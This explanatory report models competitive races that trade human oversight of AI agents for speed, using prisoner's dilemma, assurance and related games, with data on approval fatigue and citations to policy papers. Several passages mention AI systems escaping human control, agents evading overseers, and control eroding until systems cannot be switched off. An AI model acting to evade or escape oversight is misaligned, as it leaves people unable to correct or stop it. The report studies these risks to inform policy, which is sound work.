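# Game-theoretic models of races that trade human oversight for performance

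## How can giving up human oversight for an advantage be written as a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists have long used it to describe price wars and arms races, and researchers now apply it to competition in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states can often get ahead by accepting more risk. For example, they can let AI systems act without a person who can step in. Human oversight is the share of an AI system's consequential actions that people can check, stop or reverse in time, written as a number from 0 (none of them) to 1 (all of them).

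Suppose two firms maintain software for banks. Both use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as changing code, moving files and sending messages. Each firm decides what share of these actions staff must approve first. Approval takes time, so the firm that requires less of it delivers sooner. But it also runs a greater risk that an agent does something disastrous, such as wiping a client's records or knocking out a payment network that both firms depend on.

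Real companies already make this choice. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic replaced user approval with an automated check as the default way to review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes for review. The same article gives a reason not to equate approval with oversight. Users had approved 97% of the prompts. When 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after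 fifty or more prompts, which looks a lot like fatigue.

Experienced users also oversee agents differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. A firm's approval rate therefore measures its oversight only if the people who approve actions actually review them and nobody has another way to intervene. We assume both conditions hold for the two firms.

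### Players, choices, payoffs and information

The players are the two firms, A and B. Each could set oversight anywhere between 0 and 1, but two levels are enough to show the structure of the game. Under "keep", staff approve nine in ten consequential actions, and under "drop", they approve one in ten. We assume that each firm knows what every outcome is worth and chooses without seeing the other's choice.

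The payoffs here are illustrative. Each firm earns 10 if both keep oversight. If only one drops it, that firm gains 4 in new business and its rival loses 6, because investors leave as well as customers. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and each earns 10 before any losses from disasters. A firm that drops oversight also runs a one-in-ten risk that its own agents cause a disaster. In a disaster, each firm loses 10 through the broken payment network, and the firm responsible loses 10 more through lawsuits and lost clients. A firm that drops oversight therefore expects to lose 2 through its own agents, plus 1 through its rival's agents if the rival drops oversight too.

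| A's payoff, B's payoff | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A drops oversight** | 12, 3 | 7, 7 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B keeps oversight, A gets 10 by keeping it and 12 by dropping it. If B drops oversight, A gets 3 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. Dropping it is A's best response whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B. So both drop oversight and get 7 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both kept it. That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

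This game is the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. The standard notation, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), uses T for the temptation payoff from dropping oversight alone (12 here), R for the reward when both firms keep it (10), P for the punishment when both drop it (7), and S for the sucker's payoff from keeping it alone (3). A prisoner's dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S. Because dropping oversight is the dominant strategy, each firm needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it.

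### Five games from the same four payoffs

Other numbers give other games, and it helps to see which numbers do the work. Write *g* for the business a firm gains by dropping oversight alone, *l* for the business it loses by keeping it alone, and *c* for the disaster losses it expects from its own agents if it drops oversight. Then:

- T − R = *g* − *c*
- P − S = *l* − *c*

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls the first difference greed, the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and the second fear, the loss from cooperating alone. Neither word refers to an emotion. With *g* = 4, *l* = 6 and *c* = 2, both differences are positive, so a firm has a reason to drop oversight whatever it expects its rival to do. The losses that a firm expects from its rival's agents appear in neither line. They make the firm poorer, but they do not affect its choice because it cannot change them.

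| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response if the rival keeps oversight | Best response if the rival drops it | Example: T, R, P, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | drop | drop | 12, 10, 7, 3 |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | keep | drop | 9, 10, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | drop | keep | 11, 10, 1, 2 |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | keep | keep | 7, 10, −3, −2 |
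| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | drop | drop | 16, 10, 11, 3 |

The game becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, if the shared damage from a disaster is 40 for each firm instead of 10. A firm that drops oversight now expects to lose 5 through its own agents, more than the 4 it would gain by getting ahead, so greed is no longer a reason to drop it. Fear still is, because a firm that falls behind still loses 6. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms keep oversight and one in which both drop it, and a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general condition. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps oversight, then keeping it is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S, dropping it is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P, and the firm should keep it when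 the first sum is larger. In this example, that requires *p* to be above one half.

The game becomes chicken if the business figures are swapped, so that a firm gains 6 by getting ahead and loses only 4 by falling behind, while the disaster stays as in the assurance game. Each firm wants to be the only one that drops oversight, but if the other has already dropped it, the firm does better to keep its own. In both equilibria, one firm drops oversight and the other keeps it. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* notes that chicken is a famous metaphor for the nuclear stalemate, since mutual defection is the worst outcome.

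In harmony, a firm has no reason to drop oversight, even when its rival has. The original business figures produce this game if the shared damage is raised to 60. Deadlock is the opposite case. It arises if, in the first table, a firm that drops oversight also saves 4 in reviewers' wages, whatever its rival does. Both firms then prefer having no oversight (11 each) to both having it (10 each), so they have nothing to negotiate about.

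Writers on AI often assign these labels by type of situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, two rival states must decide whether to limit drones that can kill without human confirmation. The scenario defines each state's best outcome as going ahead while the other holds back, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister who thought such drones were likely to start a war by accident might rank the outcomes differently, and the same situation would then be a different game.

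### Who pays for the disaster

The loss from a disaster can be private, falling only on the firm whose agents caused it, or shared with its rivals or everyone. Who bears the loss matters as much as the size of the damage. The next example uses the original business figures and a disaster that again has a one-in-ten chance and does 50 of damage in total.

If the firm responsible bears the whole loss of 50, it expects to lose 5 by dropping oversight. That is more than the 4 it could gain, so the game is an assurance game. If the two firms bear 25 each, the firm expects to lose only 2.5 through its own agents, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If outsiders bear the whole loss, it doesn't affect the firms' payoffs. Dropping oversight is then dominant, but the firms face no dilemma, because they end up with 10 each, the same as if both had kept it. If dropping oversight also saves them wages,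 both firms prefer the outcome in which neither keeps it, and the game is a deadlock.

Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to do too little about it unless liability law or regulation makes them pay for it. They suggest that drug companies, which also gain from being early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because their industry already pays for more of its failures. Liability is limited, though, because a firm can lose no more than it has. If the firm in the first case is worth 30, its expected loss falls from 5 to 3, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. This seriously limits what lawsuits can do about the worst disasters, which matter most here.

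### One race or a long rivalry

The payoff table describes a single round, but firms that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists this "shadow of the future", along with the payoffs, among the conditions for cooperation without a central authority. John Nash had recognized the effect of repetition earlier, in his comments on an experiment in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. He described a strategy now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever.

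Suppose both firms follow this strategy in the original game, and let δ be the probability that each round leads to another. Keeping oversight throughout is worth 10/(1 − δ). Dropping it now earns 12 in this round and 7 in every later round, which is worth 12 + 7δ/(1 − δ). Keeping oversight is at least as good when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/5. The firms can therefore sustain oversight if each round has at least a 40% chance of leading to another, even though they cannot in a single round.

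Besides patience, the result depends on each firm finding out when the other has dropped oversight, and on there being a next round in which to respond. There is no next round after a disaster that ruins both firms or a decisive victory by one of them. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. They add that if progress comes in sudden leaps that put one company years ahead overnight, development looks more like a one-off game and companies have less reason to cooperate.

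### The argument in words, and what a model adds

The claim that rivalry forces people to hand control to AI is usually made without mathematics. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, and that companies insisting on strict human oversight will then probably fall behind those willing to cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They make the same argument about states that rely on people for defence or regulation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "erosion of control" through many small decisions, each sensible because it saves time or money, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy that runs on them. They also warn that officials in a race between states might accept a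 double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

In a payoff table, the competitive disadvantage in this argument is the gap between two firms' payoffs in the same outcome, where the firm that keeps oversight alone gets S and its rival gets T. S is lower than T in all five games, including harmony, so the disadvantage doesn't show which game the firms are in. A firm deciding whether to keep oversight compares its own payoffs: T with R if its rival keeps oversight, and P with S if its rival drops it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that a firm loses a lot by keeping oversight alone, which means that fear is strong. They say much less about greed, that is, whether a firm would still want to drop oversight if it knew that its rivals were keeping theirs. If it would, an agreement between the firms needs some means of enforcement;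 otherwise, they may need only good grounds to trust one another.

However, part of their case does not depend on anyone's calculations. They write that those who resist the pressure will eventually give way to those who do not. This kind of selection needs only one competitor willing to drop oversight and enough time before a disaster. A table with two fixed players cannot represent it, which is a fair objection to the simplest models. But even these models can show how much would have to change. In the first table, a firm's expected loss from its own agents must rise from 2 to more than 4 before mutual oversight can hold in a single round, and a regulator can at least try to estimate whether a given fine would do that.

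Most formal models of AI races study safety effort rather than human oversight. Safety effort is the speed or resources a developer gives up to lower the chance of disaster. For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing a system and delaying its release until it is safe enough. The racing-to-the-precipice model, a starting point for much later work, likewise has developers choose a level of safety. Reading these variables as human oversight is an interpretation, though a natural one, because in both cases a player accepts more risk to move faster. But people oversee an AI system after its developer has built it, the overseer is often a customer, and a firm that stops requiring human approval can in principle reinstate it the next day. Each result therefore needs to be re-examined before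 anyone applies it to oversight.

In some models, the players choose how much to check the AI's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes users who range from reconstructing every argument to accepting whatever the AI produces. Because checking takes effort, many drift towards acceptance, and Hila models the combined result as a prisoner's dilemma in which shared standards of knowledge decline. The players are individual users, though, and they are not racing one another.

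## Is keeping human control a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The answer depends mostly on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with the prize for winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, uses a small model to show which conditions produce each game. In the model, two rivals each choose whether to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The choice in this report is whether to keep or drop human oversight, and some of the post's assumptions fit that choice less well.

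### One model, two games

If both players keep oversight, nothing happens and each gets 0. If at least one drops it, a disaster occurs with probability *p* and both players get *D*, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. A player that drops oversight alone always wins. If both drop it, each wins half the time, and *p* stays the same because only the winner's system can cause the disaster. The four payoffs are then:

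- T = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* (dropping oversight alone)
- R = 0 (both keep it)
- P = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD* (both drop it)
- S = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD* (keeping it alone)

Suppose first that the rival keeps oversight. Dropping oversight is then better than keeping it if T > 0, which means that (1 − *p*)*W* > *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. Rearranging gives *p* < *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

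Now suppose the rival has dropped oversight. The player compares P with S, and P − S = (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2. This difference is positive whenever winning is better than losing and disaster is not certain, so the player should drop oversight too.

Below the threshold, dropping oversight is the best response to either choice, so it is the dominant strategy. Above the threshold, each player does best to copy the other, so the game is an assurance game. The post sets *L* equal to −*W*, assuming that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. With *W* = 10, *L* = −10 and *D* = −90, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

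| Chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

A player that drops oversight while its rival keeps it expects to gain 5 at 5% and lose 10 at 20%. But even at 20%, if the rival has already dropped oversight, the player gets −18 by dropping it too and −26 by keeping it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the disaster to the prize. It is 50% if the two are equally large and 1% if the disaster is 99 times as large. Because *L* does not affect the threshold, making it worse to lose to the rival cannot by itself turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although it does make it worse to be the only player who keeps oversight. This is surprising, since most arguments for racing are about how terrible it would be to lose. The result depends on what exactly happens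 when both players hold back.

### The disaster cancels out

P and S both contain the term *pD*, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other. At a 20% probability of disaster, a player whose rival has dropped oversight does 8 points better by dropping it too than by holding out (−18 against −26). If the disaster is ten times as bad, the payoffs are −180 and −188, and the difference is still 8. A higher probability of disaster narrows the gap, because it makes it less likely that anyone will be around to enjoy winning. The size of the disaster therefore matters to the choice of a player who trusts its rival to keep oversight, but not to that of a player who is sure the rival has dropped it.

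Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of AI races on this cancellation. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work that people can. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, and deploying it costs *I*. The state that comes second gets a share *s* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. In the notation used here, the payoffs are:

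- Deploying first: (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*|*D*| − *I*
- Coming second: *s*(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*|*D*|

Both lines contain the same expected loss from disaster, so a state prefers to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*s*)(1 − *p*)), which does not depend on *D*. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + *p*|*D*|)/((1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)), which rises with the size of the disaster. Between these two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

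For example, if *I* = 10, *p* = 20%, |*D*| = 90 and *s* = 0, the two thresholds are 12.5 and 35. If the system is worth 20, deploying first gives 16 − 18 − 10 = −12, and coming second gives −18. Each state therefore hurries to deploy at an expected loss of 12. Making the disaster twice as bad doesn't deter either state, because the payoffs become −30 and −36 and going first is still better by 6. It only widens the suicide region, which now runs from 12.5 to 57.5.

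The algebra is right, but it compares going first with going second and leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, both states in the example would prefer it. Tan responds that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. In the two-by-two game, this means the rival has already dropped oversight. The other player should then drop it too, in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so we can't use the suicide region to determine which game the states are playing.

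The difference matters for "warning shots", limited disasters that alert everyone to the danger. Tan expects them to have little effect unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability rules. In the two-by-two model, a warning shot that raised both players' estimate of *p* from 5% to 20% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. An agreement to restore oversight would then be an equilibrium. Both players dropping oversight would still be an equilibrium too, so the warning shot would not end a race by itself.

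The cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally likely whoever deploys first. Suppose a state puts the risk from its own system at 20% and the risk from its rival's at 30%. Going first then brings an extra benefit of 0.1 × 90 = 9, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The threshold value at which the state deploys falls from 12.5 to 1.25, and a worse disaster would make it hurry more. If the rival would instead test its system for longer and deploy it with a risk of only 10%, going first brings an extra loss of 9. The threshold then rises to 23.75 and keeps rising as the disaster gets worse, so fear of disaster does hold the state back. Since Tan assumes that risk falls with the time spent on safety research, a slower rival should also be safer.

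### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The best-known formal version is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them always develops AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared loss *c*.

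Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also imposes a shared cost *c* on both countries. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A shared cost of 10 then gives a prisoner's dilemma (T, R, P and S are 66, 60, 50 and 34), and a shared cost of 30 gives an assurance game (46, 60, 30 and 14). Once the other country has accelerated, a country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* no longer affects its choice, as in Tan's model.

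So the title names one game, but the model allows for both. Abraham and colleagues' conclusion about the United States and China is also conditional. They conclude that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

In a second version of the model, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If that probability is 10%, they can expect nine rounds of such returns. In the example with a shared cost of 30, accelerating alone loses 14 when AGI arrives. But if it also earns more than about 1.6 extra in each of the nine rounds, accelerating is the better choice overall, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues therefore include among their conditions for cooperation that the careful pace earns higher returns before AGI arrives.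 With human oversight, the careful pace is more likely to earn lower returns, because a firm that skips approvals saves time every day, and the disaster it risks may never happen.

Two other works reach the prisoner's dilemma more directly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that acceleration by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer coordinated restraint. It argues that states see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss and a catastrophe as a distant possibility, so cautious states race harder. In the two-by-two model, however, this makes *L* worse, which strengthens the reason to follow a rival but doesn't affect whether to go first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which each side's dominant policy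 is to sabotage the other. Adding the risk that AI systems will escape control or spread to dangerous users can create conditions for cooperation, which again moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game.

### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two beliefs of people who want the United States to race, and argue that they count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and the second is that states act above all to survive. If a rival's project threatens a state's survival, that state has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also be deadly to its owner if it escaped control, and rapid development makes escape more likely. Even a controlled system would give a few people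 enough power to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman's numerical example gives each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Their table has to be read this way to match their text. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument depends on their premise about survival. A state that cares only about surviving gains nothing by dominating others, so *W* is 0. The threshold *W*/(*W* + |*D*|) is then also 0, and any risk of disaster produces an assurance game. The weak point is that governments may want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim has a positive *W*, so which game it faces depends again on the probability of disaster.

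The LessWrong post replies to two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers an arms-control agreement too unstable because each side would be tempted to break out and seize a decisive lead. Hunter Ash, a commentator, says that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. He argues that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as using it. The post answers that the 50% figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of it is enough to deter, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Ash's point about nuclear weapons is still a good one, because a state that waits cannot retaliate after its rival has won. The agreement therefore has to work before anyone deploys a superintelligence.

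A reader of the same post raised an objection that is harder to answer. A superintelligence might let the leader making the decision live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. That could make *W* as large as |*D*| for the leader and bring the threshold back to 50%, even if the leader's country would never accept such a risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1, because racing increases the risk of war and of losing control. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But the first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, and even after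 the second, a state does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. An assurance game needs the payoff from racing alone to fall below 3. That seems a small further step, since a state that races alone also runs the risks that led them to lower the payoff from mutual racing.

They also dispute Tan's starting point. They think the states were not yet in a race in 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many leading models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find no sign that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, a country that starts racing because it assumes its rival is racing may cause its rival to race.

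### What remains when everyone holds back

The two-by-two model gives each player 0 if both keep oversight. This assumes that no disaster can happen and nobody wins, and neither assumption fits human oversight well.

If the chance of disaster is 5% even when both players keep oversight and 12% when one drops it, the earlier figures for *W*, *L* and *D* give each player −4.5 when both keep oversight and −2 for dropping it alone. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though 12% is above the old threshold of 10%, because the threshold has risen to 14.5%. The result depends on how much risk oversight removes, which may be less than it seems, as Anthropic's test of human approval suggested. If oversight removed no risk, the disaster would cancel out of this comparison too, and dropping oversight would be dominant at any level of danger. The players would also lose nothing by both dropping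 it, so there would be no dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A state that wants to survive will build, because 10% is the lower risk. An agreement that brought the 20% risk below 10% would reverse the decision, which is why states' ability to check on each other matters so much.

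The second assumption, that nobody wins, fits a complete halt to development. Two firms that both require human approval still compete for the same customers, so their situation is closer to the RAND model, where somebody comes first even at the careful pace. Each player then expects (*W* + *L*)/2 when both keep oversight, and the threshold becomes (*W* − *L*)/(2(*W* + |*D*|)). For *L* = −10 this is still 10%, but for *L* = −30 it is 20%. So at a 15% risk and with *L* = −30, the players are in an assurance game if restraint means a halt and in a prisoner's dilemma if it means careful competition. The fear of losing now strongly affects which game they are in, whereas it had no effect on this in the original model. This is the best argument for treating oversight as a prisoner's dilemma, and it gets stronger the more a firm stands to lose by coming second.

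### When the players disagree about the danger

So far, both players have assumed the same *p*. Suppose instead that one believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 20%. Dropping oversight is the first player's dominant strategy. The second would keep oversight if the first did too, but it knows the first won't, so it also drops oversight, expecting −18 rather than the −26 it would get by keeping oversight alone. The only equilibrium is for both to drop it. One player who believes the risk is low is therefore enough to start the race, and persuading the more worried player that the risk is even higher doesn't stop it.

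Such disagreement is likely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, whereas *p* is the risk when someone drops oversight. Still, with a threshold of 10%, people in the same field could easily disagree about which game they are in. Roussel and colleagues, who argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests, note that states act on the danger they perceive. They infer from open letters and opinion polls that perceived danger is rising, though polls of voters are weak evidence of what a government will do.

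Players can also agree on the risk but value winning differently. If one values winning at 30 instead of 10, its threshold is 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. At a risk of 20%, it drops oversight whatever its rival does, and the rival then drops oversight too.

### When others bear the loss

Limited liability weakens the case for oversight here, as it did for the two software firms. If the player who decides bears only a fraction *f* of the loss, the threshold becomes *W*/(*W* + *f*|*D*|). With the usual figures, the threshold rises from 10% to 50% if a firm can lose at most 10 of the 90. A 20% risk of disaster gave an assurance game when each player bore the full loss. It now gives payoffs of 6, 0, −2 and −10, which make a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues mention the related possibility that one country is better than another at passing the risk on to others.

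Even states that count their own losses in full ignore their rival's. Tan compares the race with a planner who adds up both states' payoffs and therefore counts the disaster twice. In the numerical example, the planner would deploy only if the system were worth at least 57.5, whereas a state that counted its own expected loss but had no rival would deploy at 35. Tan calculates that liability would have to be twice one state's loss from the disaster to make the leader wait as long as the planner, and concedes that no company or government could put up that much money. Smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

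### Does the winner take all?

There are good reasons to doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain a great deal and keep it, as nearly every argument for racing assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead in AI may not be decisive, even if a large one would be. A state that falls behind can steal the leading model, or sabotage or attack the leader's data centres. When their paper was written, AI companies could not reliably prevent theft by a determined government. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons.

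If this halves *W* to 5, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%, and more cases are assurance games. The threshold also falls if speed matters less than people think. For example, if both players would still compete while keeping oversight, and a player that drops it alone wins 70% of the time instead of always, the threshold is about 4% with the original payoffs. Roussel and colleagues find the same tendency in a model where one state may be ahead of the other. When they reduce the winner's advantage, losing control doesn't have to be as bad for a mutual pause to be stable.

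The main counterargument is that AI systems might improve their successors so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control. In the model, rapid progress therefore raises both *W* and *p*, so it could move the game toward either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

States can remove the incentive to go first by agreeing to share the prize. In Tan's model, if the two states split the value equally, neither gains by going first and each deploys only when it expects to benefit. In the numerical example, the second state would need 39% of the value before both waited as long as the planner. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when it no longer needed the loser's cooperation. Firms that compete over oversight are in an easier position, since losing a contract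 rarely ends a company and courts can enforce a deal.

### When it is neither

The game is a deadlock if the players prefer dropping oversight together to keeping it together. That cannot happen in the original example, where the gains and losses from the race add up to zero. But suppose losing the race lowers a player's payoff by only 2, because the loser also benefits from the new technology. At a 2% risk, both players then expect a payoff of about 2 if both drop oversight and 0 if both keep it. The game is a deadlock when the risk is below about 4% and a prisoner's dilemma between there and 10%. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore makes losing less bad, but at low risk it can also remove the players' interest in an agreement.

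In both chicken and harmony, a player does better by keeping oversight when its rival has dropped it. This never happens in the original model, because the second player to drop oversight adds no risk of disaster. The second player does add risk if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. If the risk is 5% when one player drops oversight, the game becomes chicken when the risk from both dropping it is above about 16%. If the risk is 20% when one player drops oversight, the game becomes harmony when the risk from both dropping it is above about 29%.

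The RAND model can also produce harmony in another way, if the careful country is more likely to come first, perhaps because accidents and public anger slow down the reckless one, or if coming second is worth more than coming first. Either change alone gives the careful country the advantage, but the two together cancel out. Abraham and colleagues also say that a larger payoff for the second country can produce chicken, but their own payoffs do not support this. In their model, chicken requires a negative *c*, which would mean that a disaster benefits everyone.

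In a richer model, the type of game changes as the risk grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety measures improve at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means that the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

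When the risk of disaster is low, the game can be a deadlock, in which both firms prefer racing together to holding back together. If two evenly matched firms race, their profits grow faster than if they keep pace with safety. The difference is (1 − *g*) times the growth rate of profits in a full race, where *g* is the speed of safety improvement as a fraction of top speed. If profits grow 4% a year in a full race and safety improves at half of top speed, the difference is 2 percentage points a year. Both firms are then better off racing if the risk of disaster is constant and below 2% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose, though everyone else might find a risk of even 1% a year appalling.

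Reportedly, Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him. If these leaders meant it, their companies are not in a deadlock. They could still be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games every player would rather they all slow down than all keep racing. Which game they are in depends on whether each company would still slow down if it were certain that the others had.

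At the high end, the result differs from the two-by-two game, where both players dropping oversight is always an equilibrium. In that game, a player that keeps oversight cannot influence what its rival does next. In the continuous model, a firm that pauses leaves its rival in the lead, and the rival, which also fears disaster, then has its own reason to stop. One firm's restraint can therefore reduce the total risk, so the cancellation fails. Human oversight may allow this kind of response, since a firm that has kept its approval staff can quickly start requiring approval again. But late restraint works slowly in this model, because systems that are already ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

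## Is it a weakest-link game?

The race is a weakest-link game if one badly supervised system is enough to cause the disaster, whoever runs it. Everyone's safety then depends on the lowest level of oversight that any player keeps. In most of the models so far, the danger came instead from the winner's system or from the most advanced firm. The term "weakest-link" describes only how the players' choices combine, not what they give up to maintain oversight, so a weakest-link game can also be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

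### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Protection from a shared disaster is a public good, because protecting one firm doesn't reduce the protection of others, and nobody can exclude a firm that contributed nothing. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this total-effort rule with the weakest-link rule, under which the amount is the smallest individual contribution, and the best-shot rule, under which it is the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. If the city depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to its safety. If the wall is uneven, only its lowest point matters. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

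AI safety has examples of each. Suppose the software firms' products all use the same open-source code, much of it written by AI agents. Every hour anyone spends reviewing the code removes some flaws, so its safety depends on total effort. The firms' shared payment network is a weakest-link case if an attacker can get in through whichever firm checks its agents least. Research can be a best-shot case. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to catch agents that evade their overseers, everyone can use it, and the second-best method adds little.

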